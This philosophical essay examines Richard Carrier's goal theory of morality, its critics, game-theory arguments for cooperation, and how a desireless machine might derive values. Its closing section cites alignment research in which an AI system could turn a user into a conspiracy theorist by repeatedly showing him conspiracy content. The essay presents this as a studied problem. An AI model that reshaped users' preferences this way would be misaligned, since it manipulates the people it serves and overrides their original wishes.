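# Richard Carrier's goal theory of morality and the values of machines

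## What is a moral fact on Carrier's theory?

Richard Carrier is an American historian of the ancient world who also writes philosophy as an atheist and naturalist. Since 2005 he has defended what he calls goal theory, which says that you morally ought to do whatever best achieves what you would want most if you were informed and rational. He has applied it to artificial minds as well as human ones.

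The theory belongs to metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral claims are about and whether any of them are true. Moral realism is the view that some of them are. Many philosophers reserve the name for views on which moral claims are also stance-independent, meaning true regardless of anyone's desires, attitudes or standards. Carrier calls himself a realist, and if his argument works, he is one in the first sense. He doesn't try to show that moral claims are stance-independent.

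He also relies on Immanuel Kant's distinction between two kinds of "ought". A hypothetical imperative holds because the agent has a goal that the action serves. For example, if you want to catch the nine o'clock train, you ought to leave now. If you no longer want to catch the train, that "ought" no longer applies. A categorical imperative is supposed to bind you whatever your goals are. Kant thought morality consisted of categorical imperatives, so that you ought not to lie even if lying would get you everything you want. Carrier thinks no categorical imperative is true and that morality doesn't need them.

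Carrier's favorite example is that a surgeon ought to sterilize her instruments, which he says is true because sterilizing them is necessary to her goals. If her goal is to keep the patient alive, the "ought" rests on the facts that she wants the patient to live and that dirty instruments kill patients. Both facts hold whether or not she believes them, so a surgeon who had never heard of germs would still be making a mistake if she skipped the step. Her desire is a fact like any other because, as Carrier points out in a blog post against the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau, psychologists can find out what people want. He also gives the example of suturing, where several techniques may close a wound equally well. In that case the surgeon ought to use one of them, but there is no fact about which one she ought to use.

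In the same post, Carrier says that moral judgments work just like surgical ones but with a different goal. To find that goal, he starts from the idea that the moral thing to do is what a person ought to do above all else. Only what the person would want above all else could support that "ought".

### From happiness to all possible universes

Carrier first set out the theory in his book *Sense and Goodness without God* (2005). In the central passage, which Benjamin Cain quotes in *Against Richard Carrier's Case for Natural Morality* (2016), Carrier names the desire for happiness as the single core value and says he agrees with Aristotle and the philosopher Richard Taylor about this. He derives every other value from this desire and the facts of the universe. By happiness he means "an abiding contentment", not passing pleasure.

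The second statement was a chapter called "Moral Facts Naturally Exist (and Science Could Find Them)", in *The End of Christianity* (2011), a collection edited by John Loftus. It added formal syllogisms, which four philosophy professors reviewed. By the time Carrier returned to the subject in a 2013 blog post, he had replaced happiness with the broader notion of satisfaction with one's life, to cover cases where people give up their happiness. On this account, someone who would rather die than do something despicable is choosing the most satisfying of a few very poor options. In the post, Carrier treated the claim that everyone wants satisfaction most as a scientific hypothesis about *Homo sapiens*. He suspected that it might hold for conscious agents generally, but told readers to set aside objections about aliens and robots, for whom there might be different moralities.

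That restriction is gone from *Objective Moral Facts Exist in All Possible Universes* (2025), which Carrier published in the journal *Religions*, in a special issue on whether ethics is possible without God. His target is the theist who says that moral facts need God to ground them. If moral facts exist in every possible universe that contains a rational agent, God or no God, then the theist is wrong. The argument is short:

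- True moral facts are the imperatives that supersede all other imperatives.
- For any rational agent, some true hypothetical imperatives supersede all other imperatives.
- So for any rational agent there are true moral facts.

Carrier calls beliefs and desires rational when an agent arrives at them from true facts without fallacy. Being rational in this sense takes more than being good at getting what you want.

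The conclusion follows if one reads the opening line as Carrier intends, as the claim that being a moral fact is the same thing as being an imperative that nothing overrides. The claim about hypothetical imperatives could fail if some rational agent had no goals, or if some other kind of imperative overrode hypothetical ones. Carrier thinks a rational agent must have goals, since being rational is already a goal. He also thinks nobody has ever shown that other kinds of imperative exist.

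This account doesn't specify what the moral facts are, and Carrier says explicitly that working them out is a separate project. Many will depend on local conditions. For example, he says murder would not be wrong if killing people always made them spring back to life healed and invigorated. He expects some principle like "cause the least unnecessary harm" to hold in every universe, though what counts as harm would vary with the local physics. He offers this principle as a working example, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

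### Kant, Foot and Smith

Carrier argues that even Kant's categorical imperative, the obvious candidate for an imperative that outranks hypothetical ones, is hypothetical.

Carrier gives two arguments that Kant's moral commands depend on what you want. Kant's best-known formula tells you to act only on a rule that you could will to be a universal law. In a 2015 post, Carrier argues that people have to decide which laws to will by looking at what would happen if everybody followed them, so they choose laws for the consequences they want. His second argument is about motive. Kant says that by obeying the moral law a man gains a "greater inner worth of his own person", and that even the most hardened scoundrel wishes for this. Carrier takes this wish to be the unstated condition in Kant's command. On his reading, you ought to obey if you want to be a person of worth, and he thinks everybody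 does.

A Kantian won't be moved by the point about the scoundrel, because Kant may be explaining why people care about the moral law, not claiming that it binds them because they care. Carrier also has a dilemma that doesn't depend on how one reads Kant. If an agent has some reason to want to follow a categorical imperative, the imperative is hypothetical; if the agent has no such reason, it is hard to see in what sense the agent ought to follow it. The dilemma assumes that an "ought" is true of you only if you would be motivated to act on it once informed and rational. People who believe in categorical imperatives deny this, but plenty of others accept it, including some of Carrier's critics. *On 'Moral Facts Naturally Exist (And Science Could Find Them)' (Pt. 2)* (2011), a blog review with a serious reservation about the chapter, agrees that morality deals in hypothetical imperatives and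 that what you have reason to do depends on your psychology.

Carrier takes the idea of morality as a system of hypothetical imperatives from the philosopher Philippa Foot, who used that phrase as the title of a 1972 paper. He regards it as a fourth option beside theories based on consequences, duty and virtue, and he thinks it unites the other three. In 1972 Foot allowed that someone who doesn't care about morality's ends can ignore its rules without being irrational, whereas Carrier thinks such a person must have a fact wrong or have reasoned badly. How far Foot stood by the thesis later is also disputed. Carrier thinks she tested its limits in her last work without explicitly abandoning it.

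The part about being informed and rational is closer to the view of Michael Smith, an Australian philosopher. Carrier cites his book *The Moral Problem* (1994) for the meaning of "ought". On this view, saying that you should do something means that you would do it if you understood the reasons that would lead even you to agree it was best.

Taken literally, this gives the wrong answer about the surgeon. A surgeon with all the facts would know which of her scalpels were already clean and wouldn't sterilize those. The actual surgeon can't see bacteria, so she ought to sterilize all of them. Smith avoids the problem by asking what your fully rational self would want you to do in your actual circumstances, including your ignorance. Carrier presumably means the same, since he counts limits on knowledge among the circumstances that determine what you ought to do.

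Smith, unlike Carrier, thinks there are moral facts only if all fully rational people would converge on the same desires. Carrier thinks they largely would, but his argument that moral facts exist doesn't depend on it. He says that if the facts differed from person to person, they would still exist, and each would be true for the person concerned.

### In what sense this is realism

In *Is there an objectively true morality?*, Carrier observes that having a feeling or an opinion is itself an objective fact about the world, which a good enough brain scanner could confirm. So facts about what you want are objective, even though wanting happens in your head. What you would come to want after learning more is also an objective fact. On this view, you can be mistaken about what you ought to do for the same reason you can be mistaken about the shape of the Earth.

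On Carrier's theory, moral facts depend on the desires you would have after learning the truth and thinking it through, not on your current desires or anyone's opinion about morality. When a commenter asked whether morality can be objective if it needs desires and goals to exist, Carrier replied that he derives morality from them and that nothing else is required. He also distinguishes "objective" from "universal". On his view, a morality that varied between individuals could still be objective.

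This position is coherent, and it is realist in the sense that some moral claims are true. But it isn't the stance-independent realism that philosophers like Shafer-Landau defend. If a fully informed and rational agent wanted cruelty most, goal theory implies that the agent ought to be cruel, while a believer in stance-independent moral facts would say that the agent was still doing wrong. Carrier argues in response that informed agents end up wanting compassion and honesty, so the case arises only under bizarre conditions.

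### Is it true by definition?

Carrier openly says that his opening premise is a definition, and in the 2013 post he calls it a tautology. He argues that if you define "moral" some other way, there will be cases in which you ought to do something other than what your morality recommends. In his view, a true imperative is one you ought to follow, so in those cases your moral imperative is false and his is true.

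One commenter on the Shafer-Landau post objected that this was merely Carrier's definition of morality. Carrier answered that whatever you call it, it is still what you ought most to do.

This seems right as a reply to someone quibbling over a label. If there is something you ought to do above everything else, you should want to know what it is, whatever it's called. But without the word "moral", the argument is no longer tied to what people normally have in mind when they worry about morality, such as not murdering each other. Carrier accepts this. He says that concern for others can't be part of the definition of a moral fact, and that it is analytically possible that Ayn Rand was right and only selfishness is moral, so evidence has to rule that out. The two-premise argument, if sound, therefore shows that there is always a fact about what a rational agent should do, but leaves open whether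 that fact resembles morality.

The step from "superseded" to "false" is also a problem. A hypothetical imperative is a conditional. "If you want the patient to live, you ought to sterilize the instruments" remains true of a surgeon who wants something else more, such as to escape a burning hospital, even though it isn't the imperative she should act on. Carrier's argument works only if a "true" imperative is one that tells you what you ought to do all things considered. He can define it that way, but many people think morality is one of the things considered. They would say that you can have a genuine moral duty to repay a debt and yet, on balance, have more reason not to. Carrier's definition gives them no way to say so. He has shown only that they use "moral" for something other reasons can outweigh, which doesn't mean they are confused.

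Cain makes the opposite objection, that the definition is too broad. If moral imperatives are whatever serves your ultimate goal of happiness, then "if you want to be happy, you ought to clip your toenails" looks like a moral imperative, and so does turning off the television when you have finished with it. Cain takes this to show that Carrier hasn't told us what morality is. In his 2025 article, which isn't addressed to Cain, Carrier accepts something close to this consequence. He says that all behavior is in some way moral or immoral, and that eating well when you can applies the moral imperative to avoid unnecessary harm. That sounds odd, though less so if "moral" only means "permitted by whatever you ought to do most".

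### Getting an "ought" from facts

The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Moral Realism*, objects to the logic Carrier used in an earlier blog post. Carrier argued that if your car is low on oil, an engine without oil will seize up, and you don't want that, then you ought to change the oil. Carroll thinks this is fine as everyday reasoning but leaves out a premise, namely that we ought to do what would bring about what we want. Unlike the other premises, this one can't be tested by experiment. He says that calling it the definition of "ought" doesn't help, because you can't prove that Wilt Chamberlain was the greatest basketball player of all time by defining that phrase to mean Wilt Chamberlain.

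Carrier replied in the comments that Carroll had ignored his definition of "ought" and was attacking a straw man. He added that his post was about what sort of thing a moral fact is, and that he had made his case for what the moral facts are in other work. Carroll then responded to Carrier's definition, on which what we ought to do is what we would do if we reasoned logically and knew all the relevant facts. He said that even if we accept this definition, we still need a separate moral axiom.

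Carrier has the stronger argument on the narrow point of logic. If "ought" just means "would, if informed and logical", then a statement about what you ought to do is a statement about how you would behave under certain conditions, and enough facts about you and the world will entail it without a further axiom. But Carroll's basketball example still has some force, because one can ask whether people mean that by "ought". It seems you could still wonder whether to do what your better-informed self would do, especially if you suspect that self would be cruel. Carrier says his definition is what the word means in practice in every language. That is an empirical claim about usage, and he supports it mostly by paraphrasing examples.

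Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who trained as a biologist, agrees with Carrier that all imperatives are hypothetical but denies that this makes ethics a branch of science. Mathematics has hypothetical imperatives too, since anyone who wants to prove Pythagoras' theorem needs certain axioms and deductive steps, yet nobody concludes that mathematics is empirical. He also thinks Carrier's attempt to merge the rival moral theories is confused, because Kant asked which acts are right and Aristotle asked what sort of life to lead.

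Carrier's later post on Shafer-Landau answers the point about mathematics, although he doesn't direct the answer at Pigliucci. He says moral facts "are only ever discovered a posteriori", meaning from experience, because nobody can work out by reasoning alone what people want most or which behavior will get it for them. This is plausible for the theory as he stated it in 2013, when it rested on a hypothesis about human psychology. In the 2025 version, he holds that some moral facts are the same for all rational agents in all possible worlds and that one can deduce them from "pure reason". His answer fits this version less well, because such facts look much more like Pythagoras' theorem than like facts about surgery.

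Cain's main objection is that we can't learn from science what to desire. Doctors discovered how to keep people alive, but people valued being alive long before medical science existed, and a species that didn't care about its health could learn the same biology without treating any of it as advice. Carrier would agree with nearly all of this. He claims that we can discover through science what we desire and what we would desire if we knew more, and that no further question remains about what we ought to desire.

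The theory therefore depends heavily on "what we would desire if we knew more", which Cain also criticizes. He argues that nobody will ever have all the relevant facts, so any claim about what such a person would want is speculation and not science. This seems too strong. Scientists often make claims about what would happen under conditions that never occur, and Carrier treats how a brain would change its desires in response to information as an objective fact about that brain. Cain's example of *Star Wars* and *Star Trek* fans is more convincing. They could know everything about both fictional universes and still argue forever about which is better, so more information may not settle what a person wants most. Carrier can allow for ties, as with the sutures, and for differences between people, but the theory becomes less informative the more often he has to do so.

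### Are moral facts too different from natural ones?

Paul Nicholas Clarke wrote a doctoral thesis on goal theory at the University of London, *Reconsidering the Nature of Moral Reality: Goal Theory Unpacked and Evaluated* (2019). Carrier cites it to support his claims that some true hypothetical imperatives supersede all others and that you ought to do what you would prefer when informed and reasoning without fallacy. Anyone who defends the theory has to answer two objections, either of which would refute it if correct.

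One objection is that there are categorical reasons, which apply to people whatever they want. The usual example is a contented torturer, who has no desire that stopping would serve. If he nevertheless has a reason to stop, then some reasons don't come from goals, and the claim that hypothetical imperatives supersede all others is in doubt. A goal theorist has to say either that the torturer would want to stop if he knew more, or that he has no reason to stop and the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him. Carrier can give either answer. Believers in categorical reasons find the second intolerable, and it's not clear that any argument could change either side's mind about it.

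The other is that normative facts, facts about what one ought to do, are too different in kind from natural facts to be identical with them. Carrier quotes a version of this from the philosopher David Copp, who describes a "stubborn feeling" that facts about right and wrong have something in common which no natural fact could have. Carrier responds by pointing to medicine, engineering and agriculture, which are full of discoveries about what one ought to do, none of which seem to need anything beyond the natural world. This answers the claim that no natural fact could support an "ought". But someone with Copp's feeling can accept that answer and reply that the feeling is about an "ought" that doesn't lapse, whereas a surgeon's "ought" lapses if she stops caring about the patient. Goal theory implies that no "ought" of the kind Copp has in mind exists. If so, the feeling is mistaken, and a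 goal theorist should explain why so many people have it.

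## Would every rational agent want to be moral?

The two-premise argument doesn't rule out that the true morality is selfish, and Carrier says that if it is, our disliking it won't make it false. But he thinks the evidence suggests that it isn't selfish. In *Objective Moral Facts Exist in All Possible Universes*, he distinguishes selfishness, or not caring about other people, from "self-interested selflessness", or caring about them because doing so is good for you. He expects informed, rational agents to care about others for that reason.

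Many people will call this egoism, the view that you ought to do whatever serves your own interests. Carrier objects to the label because it misleads people, not because it's false. In the comments on *The Real Basis of a Moral World*, he compares using it to saying that a mammal lives in your house when you mean yourself, which leads your listener to imagine an animal.

One person objected that the goal of helping your mother is for her to be helped, not for you to feel good. Carrier replied in an October 2011 blog post that people often misread their own motives. Something must move you to help her when you could be lazy instead, and he thinks it is always a desire for a satisfied state of mind, which includes not feeling that you have failed her. But it is hard to see why helping her would satisfy you unless you already wanted her to be better off. Joseph Butler made this point against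 egoists in the eighteenth century. Carrier could concede it and still argue that you would choose a life in which you care about other people.

### Living with yourself

Carrier's first argument for this is about self-regard. If you despise cruel people and then become cruel, consistency requires you to despise yourself. You could avoid this by deceiving yourself, but then your contentment would rest on a false belief, and goal theory counts only what you would want if your beliefs were true. He doesn't think pretending to be good would work either. Pretenders miss the pleasures of feeling compassion, and they have to keep up an effort that will probably fail eventually.

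In the 2011 post he tests the argument on a magic pill. If you take it, a thousand people die horribly, you get a thousand years of fully satisfying life, and you forget that the victims ever existed. Carrier asks whether you would rather be, right now, a mass murderer who has forgotten it or someone with reasonably accurate memories of what they have done. He expects you to choose the second person at every moment of the thousand years, which would mean that you would never prefer the murderer's life if you knew the facts.

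This argument works on people who already care about the victims. Someone who feels nothing for strangers wouldn't become what he despises by taking the pill. Carrier answers that such a person is already malignant, and that a malignant character greatly lowers a person's satisfaction with life. The argument therefore depends on the empirical claim that people without compassion are worse off for lacking it.

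### Are psychopaths unhappy?

Psychopaths are the obvious test case. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, manipulation, shallow emotions and impulsive behavior. Carrier says psychopaths are discontented because they miss out on the joys of compassion and have poor relationships. He cites several studies, including a 2014 paper by Ashley Love and Mark Holder of the University of British Columbia.

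In a thesis on the same question, *The relations between subjective well-being, psychopathy, and the NEO big five personality*, Love gave 436 undergraduates two questionnaires about psychopathic traits and several about well-being. Students with higher psychopathy scores were more depressed and less satisfied with their lives. The scores accounted for 16.6% of the variance in depression, 13.8% in life satisfaction and between 6.1% and 20% in happiness.

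These are respectable numbers for personality research, but they are consistent with many callous people being content. The figure for life satisfaction is equivalent to a correlation of about -0.37. If both traits follow bell curves, almost four in ten students with above-average psychopathy scores would still be more satisfied than the average student.

Love also measured the "Big Five" personality traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Once she took these into account, the psychopathy scores explained nothing further. So the unhappiness might come from something like emotional instability rather than a lack of compassion. But it might also come from low agreeableness, which is fairly close to callousness, so her result doesn't refute Carrier.

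Love and Holder then surveyed 431 students about their romantic relationships. According to alumni UBC's *Are Psychopaths Happy?*, students with more psychopathic traits had worse relationships and lower well-being, as Carrier would predict. The researchers did not say which caused which.

A larger survey fits his view less well. *The relationship between psychopathic personality, well-being, and adaptive traits in undergraduates* (2023) sorted 2,209 Canadian students, 84% of them women, into four groups by their psychopathic traits and their "adaptive" traits, which are useful traits that tend to go with psychopathy. Students above average on both reported high well-being, as did students with only the adaptive traits. Some of Carrier's other evidence is thin. *Female Psychopathy and Mortality* (Vaurio, Lähteenvuo and colleagues, 2022) followed just 16 psychopathic women and 41 other offenders,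 and found that both groups had higher mortality than the general population.

At most, correlations like these show that humans with psychopathic traits tend to do worse in human societies. They don't show that a particular callous person would be happier with more compassion. Even with better methods, studies of psychopaths would tell us little about a perfectly rational agent who doesn't care about anyone. Carrier himself says that psychopathy drives people to act irrationally against their own interests. If he is right, psychopaths may be unhappy because they are irrational. Such studies would tell us even less about an agent without human emotions.

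### Why cooperation pays

Carrier's other argument, which doesn't depend on human feelings, comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, you do better by defecting whatever the other player does, since you get 5 instead of 3 if they cooperate and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would have got by cooperating.

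Playing repeatedly changes this, because players can respond to earlier moves. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments between computer programs, and tit-for-tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate every time and each score 3 points a round.

Suppose that Anna and Ben both play strict tit-for-tat, and in round 3 Anna defects by mistake.

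| Round | Anna | Ben | Anna's points | Ben's points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

They now take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 points a round until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake might restore cooperation, or it might leave them both defecting and getting 1 point each. If random mistakes keep happening, the pair will in the long run spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible combinations of moves. They will then average 2.25 points, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins.

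Forgiveness fixes this. Suppose each player ignores one defection in three. After Anna's mistake, the players retaliate twice on average before one of them forgives, and then both go back to getting 3 points. The pair loses one point in each round with a single defection, because they get 5 between them instead of 6. So they lose about three points in total from the mistake, whereas under strict tit-for-tat they lose a point every round.

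Players who forgive too often give others a reason to cheat. If you deliberately defect against a cooperator, you gain 2 points now and lose 3 points in the next round if the other player retaliates. If players forgive more than one defection in three, your expected loss is less than 2 points, so you gain on average by cheating occasionally.

Another repair is contrition, in which a player who defected by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating. Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that generosity works very well against players who haven't adapted to mistakes, but favored contrition against players who have.

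Carrier recommends a strategy he calls modulated tit-for-tat. You start by cooperating, punish only defectors, sometimes forgive them, and stop cooperating altogether with people who keep exploiting you. He says computer models show this to be "the ideal behavior in all possible systems", and that you put it into practice through honesty and compassion, tempered by reasonableness.

The models don't support anything this general. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) compares 195 strategies across many tournaments and reports that no single type dominates when the environment varies. When players sometimes made mistakes, even the top-ranked strategies did well in some tournaments and badly in others. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015), Rapoport, Seale and Colman reanalyzed Axelrod's first tournament and argued that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's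 design, the payoffs and the measure of success. Carrier can fairly say that reciprocity with some forgiveness is a good policy in many settings, but he hasn't shown that it's the best one in every possible society.

Even the simple result with Anna and Ben needs three assumptions. One is that they will probably meet again. Cheating a strict tit-for-tat player gains you 2 points now and loses you 3 in the next round, so you come out ahead on average if the chance of a next round is below two in three. In the 2020 tournaments, defectors started winning once that chance fell below nine in ten.

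Players also need to notice defections and have enough power to make retaliation hurt. A slave can't do much to an owner who refuses to cooperate, while the owner can do terrible things to the slave. When Carrier discusses slavery, he says that a slave owner would prefer a different life if he knew certain facts about being one, and doesn't rely on the slaves' ability to retaliate. That may be true, but it repeats the argument from self-regard.

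Carrier also considers someone with perfect knowledge, who could choose to lie and cheat only when nothing bad would follow. He accepts that this person would be right to do so, but he thinks such opportunities are few, because the cheat's conscience would still hurt and the neighbors would take extreme measures against anyone with that ability. Neither reason would apply to a cheat who had no conscience and was too powerful for the neighbors to stop.

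An agent can cooperate with people without caring about them. Carrier says that people with compassionate and honest habits will follow the best strategy more reliably than people who have to calculate each time. This is plausible for humans, who get tired and tempted, but an agent that could follow any strategy without effort wouldn't need to feel compassion.

### Different bodies, different worlds

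Carrier thinks some moral facts are universal, because they follow from being a rational agent, and others are contingent, because they depend on the agent's body and world. He therefore doesn't claim that all rational agents should behave alike. In his imagined world where killing people heals them, the universal principle against unnecessary harm still applies, but killing doesn't break it. A civilized species of asexual jellyfish would have no facts about sexual morality. Circumstances also matter within our world, which is why killing in self-defense isn't murder.

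Carrier suggests that reasonableness, compassion and honesty may be virtues in every possible world. Reasonableness is the easiest to defend, because if acting unreasonably were best, it would be the reasonable choice. But this makes reasonableness universal by leaving what it requires almost entirely undefined. The harm principle has a similar weakness, because whether a harm is necessary depends on what you are trying to achieve. An agent whose greatest desire involved hurting people could call the harm necessary. Requiring compassion would exclude that agent, but Carrier can't assume that compassion is universal, and both of his arguments for it rely on conditions that some worlds might not meet.

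Carrier also allows that there may be several equally good value systems, an idea he credits to Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and author. Harris pictures value systems as a landscape with more than one peak. A value that works well in one system may cause trouble in another, so you have to choose a whole system and stick to it. Carrier compares this to traffic law, where driving on the left is as safe as driving on the right, but only if everyone on the same roads keeps to one side.

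Traffic is a convenient example because all the drivers want to arrive safely. Harris assumes something similar about morality, that the height of a peak measures the well-being of conscious creatures. Carrier criticizes him for assuming this without evidence. On goal theory, the right measure is how satisfied the agent would be, and Carrier suspects that ideal agents would sometimes act against general well-being. He also says that the answer to what matters most "may be parochial", in which case different people or groups would still differ when fully rational and informed. This is a much bigger concession than the one about traffic, because if what is best for one person is worst for another, they can't settle the matter by agreeing on a convention, as drivers can.

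### Wanting different things

The 2011 blog review *On 'Moral Facts Naturally Exist (And Science Could Find Them)' (Pt. 2)* shares Carrier's view of reasons but argues that an "ought" claim can be true of you even when you have no reason to act on it. Following the philosopher Stephen Finlay, the reviewer thinks that every "ought" is relative to some end, which we normally infer from context. "You ought to eat green vegetables" means roughly that eating them is your best way to stay healthy, which is true even if you don't care about your health. Similarly, it can be true that Josephine ought not to fire her pistol into the air when she celebrates, even if nothing she wants gives her a reason to refrain.

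Carrier replied in the comments with the reviewer's other example, a man called Michael who ought to give to UNICEF. If Michael wants the opposite of whatever end the donation serves, he ought not to give, and Carrier says the two claims can't both be true. But they can if they refer to different ends, just as a road can be right for the station and wrong for the airport. Carrier's better reply is that only the "ought" that fits Michael's own desires will motivate him, and that the other just describes what somebody else wants him to do. The reviewer agrees about motivation but thinks moral language may be about the other "ought" anyway. If so, Carrier has explained what Michael has most reason to do without showing that it's the moral thing to do.

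A commenter called Yair raised a more serious doubt. He agreed with Carrier about what people rationally ought to do, and at first thought their remaining disagreement was only about words. But he suspected that no single set of moral teachings serves the basic desires of every human, and that cultures breed some of those desires into people. Carrier could be right about the nature of reasons even if Yair's suspicion is correct.

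Similar issues came up in Carrier's 2011 debate with Mike McKay, who defended Alonzo Fyfe's desire utilitarianism. Under this theory, a desire is good or bad depending on whether it tends to fulfill or thwart other desires, including other people's. The desire to own slaves is bad because it tends to thwart the slaves' desires. Carrier asked why the slave owner should care about those. He argued that his own theory completes Fyfe's by giving priority, when desires conflict, to the ones that would satisfy the agent most. Otherwise, he thinks, you can keep asking forever why one desire matters more than another.

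McKay answered that some desires have no further reason behind them, such as his desire for his family to be well. Carrier insisted that McKay has this desire because it satisfies him more than the alternatives. McKay also asked for evidence that everything that benefits an individual benefits other people. Carrier said he had claimed only that what most satisfies an individual usually benefits others too. He also had not claimed that informed and rational people always act for the good of others. He thinks it would be immoral to give up all your property and income for other people's sake.

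"Usually" leaves the difficult cases open. When asked what to say to a ruthless dictator, Carrier replied that nothing will persuade him if he is irrational or insane, and that a rational, sane person wouldn't be a ruthless dictator because much better lives are available. A moral claim can be true without persuading everyone, but whether a rational person could be a dictator is the question in dispute. If we call a dictator irrational because he knows all the facts and still wants to be one, no dictator could count as evidence against the theory. Carrier needs independent evidence that dictators would be more satisfied with other lives.

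In comments from 2025, Carrier says that every informed, rational agent must want satisfaction above all, since even an agent that preferred to be dissatisfied would be satisfied by getting its wish. The word "satisfaction" is a problem here too. On this reading everyone shares the goal, but only because it puts no limit on what they can want, so two agents can both want satisfaction and find it in incompatible things.

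Carrier accepts this for other species. One reader suggested that rational beings descended from solitary, territorial animals might do best without compassion. Carrier answered that they would still achieve their goals more reliably by cooperating, so they would almost always reach the same virtues. He also imagines intelligent ants, for whom individual liberty might not matter, and thinks that humans and ants could each live by their own standards and negotiate where they clash. If the ants could survive only by eating people, and no compromise were possible, he says the rational response would be total war. He says the same of the hostile machines in the *Terminator* films, and expects such cases to be extremely rare.

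Whether the two sides negotiate will often depend on how strong they are. Carrier says most psychopaths obey the law because they can foresee that total war with everyone else would end badly for them. An agent that expected to win such a war wouldn't have that reason to obey the law.

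## How could a machine given one desire work out what to value?

Carrier's answers about ants and psychopaths concern creatures that already want things. In November 2021 he published *The Objective Value Cascade*, a blog essay about a mind that doesn't want anything yet. In it he asks whether we value things like knowledge and friendship only because we evolved to, or whether a perfectly rational machine with none of our instincts would choose them too. In a January 2025 comment, he describes the essay as the ground level of his theory, which supports his case for being moral.

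Carrier begins with the film *Serenity*, in which a government drugs the people of the planet Miranda to make them docile. The drug removes all their desires, and they sit at their desks until they starve. He thinks a conscious computer would be just as inert if its makers gave it no desires. It might have random thoughts, but it wouldn't care about any of them. Nobody could argue it into caring, because you can only persuade someone by appealing to something they already want. He says God would have the same problem, and that if God has a good reason to value things, atheists can use that reason too.

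The machine's makers have to supply a desire, and Carrier thinks one is enough. He thinks they should make the machine want to know whether anything is worth valuing. You couldn't get an answer to that question from a machine that didn't want to answer it. The machine would then reason from this one desire to a whole set of values, a process Carrier calls a value cascade.

### From one desire to four values

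The machine first checks the desire it started with. It can keep investigating or go inert. If it goes inert, it will never find anything worth pursuing, whereas Carrier gives it a 50% chance of finding something if it investigates. He bases this number on the principle of indifference, under which possibilities count as equally likely when there is no evidence either way. A rational machine would want anything that turned out to be worth pursuing, so going inert risks missing something it would want. The machine concludes that its makers were right to give it the desire.

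The exact probability doesn't matter much, because even a 1% chance would justify a search that had no downside. But this reasoning works only if the machine cares about missing out, and it cares only because of the desire it is checking. Carrier accepts this. When a commenter asked whether he had found an "ought" that needs no prior desire, he said no. The first desire has to come from outside, and the machine can only endorse it afterwards.

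The second and third core values are knowledge and rationality, which the machine needs to answer its question. Carrier adds that almost any other desire would also lead to them, because you're less likely to get what you want by reasoning badly from false beliefs. He grants that you might sometimes be better off irrational or ignorant, but says you would have to be rational and informed to find that out. This is the most secure part of the cascade, but it makes knowledge and rationality valuable as tools, so a machine with just these three values would want only as much knowledge as its question required.

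The fourth is eudaimonia, Aristotle's word for happiness, which Carrier translates as satisfaction with one's life. The machine compares a world in which it can be satisfied with a world in which it can't. Only the first contains something it would want and enjoy, so it programs itself to want as much eudaimonia as possible.

It then applies the same method to company and compassion. Carrier uses "compassion" to mean a capacity for empathy that lets you share other people's joys. A machine in company can still spend time alone, but one that is alone in the world has no one to join. He concludes that a life with company and compassion offers all the satisfactions of the other lives, plus some they lack.

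That doesn't settle the matter, because company and compassion do more than add options. Empathy also lets you share people's misery, and companions can hurt you or refuse to leave you alone. Carrier says that when a choice brings both new goods and new evils, the machine has to weigh them, and he expects compassion to come out far ahead. Whether it does will depend on how happy the other people are and how they treat the machine.

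Some of the machine's choices will be arbitrary. Carrier doesn't think it matters whether the machine admires a strong jaw or, as a jellyfish might, a gleam of slime. But he thinks it has reason to find something beautiful, and a practical reason to share human tastes if it will live among humans. It can't adopt every possible desire, because some conflict, so it looks for the combination that would satisfy it most. From there, he argues for morality mostly by using the game-theory case for cooperation.

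### Asking your future selves

The step to eudaimonia is the hardest to justify, because at that point the machine wants only to answer a question and has no obvious reason to care about being happy. Carrier answers with a thought experiment in which the machine, called Version 0, compares two possible future selves. Version 1 never feels or cares about happiness, and Version 2 does. Version 0 imagines asking each of them, once fully informed, whether it would trade places with the other. Carrier says Version 2 would refuse and Version 1 would accept, because Version 1 would learn that Version 2 has access to things it lacks. So Version 0 chooses to become Version 2. It can make this choice without already wanting happiness, as long as it knows it will be glad to have it.

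He compares this to someone who has never seen any classical art or architecture. They can imagine one future self who went to see some and says it was worth it, and another who stayed at home and has no argument against going. This is a sensible way to decide, but the person deciding presumably wants worthwhile experiences, and Version 0 doesn't.

Version 1's answer is also odd, because it doesn't care about happiness. Telling it that Version 2 is happy gives it a new fact but no new desire, so it seems to have no reason to want to trade. Elsewhere in the essay, Carrier says that this version "will by definition have no preference either way", and that Version 2 wins because nobody argues against it. That's a different argument from the one in which both future selves choose happiness.

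The argument that treats Version 1 as abstaining is better. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what an AI system should do when its actions can change a person's preferences. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the standards of every self the person might become. If Version 1 is indifferent to everything, every policy is equally good by its standards, so whatever Version 2 likes best is best by the standards of both, and there is no ambiguity. If Version 0 is willing to be guided by its future selves, this is a respectable reason to become Version 2.

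But this works only because one of the selves is blank. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. The original Bob never wants to see them, the converted Bob always does, and neither would trade places with the other. Say the first showing, which the original Bob judges, scores -100, and every later one, which the converted Bob judges, scores +100. If you count what Bob wants at each moment, the total is positive by the third showing, but if you count only what he originally wanted, the system should never start.

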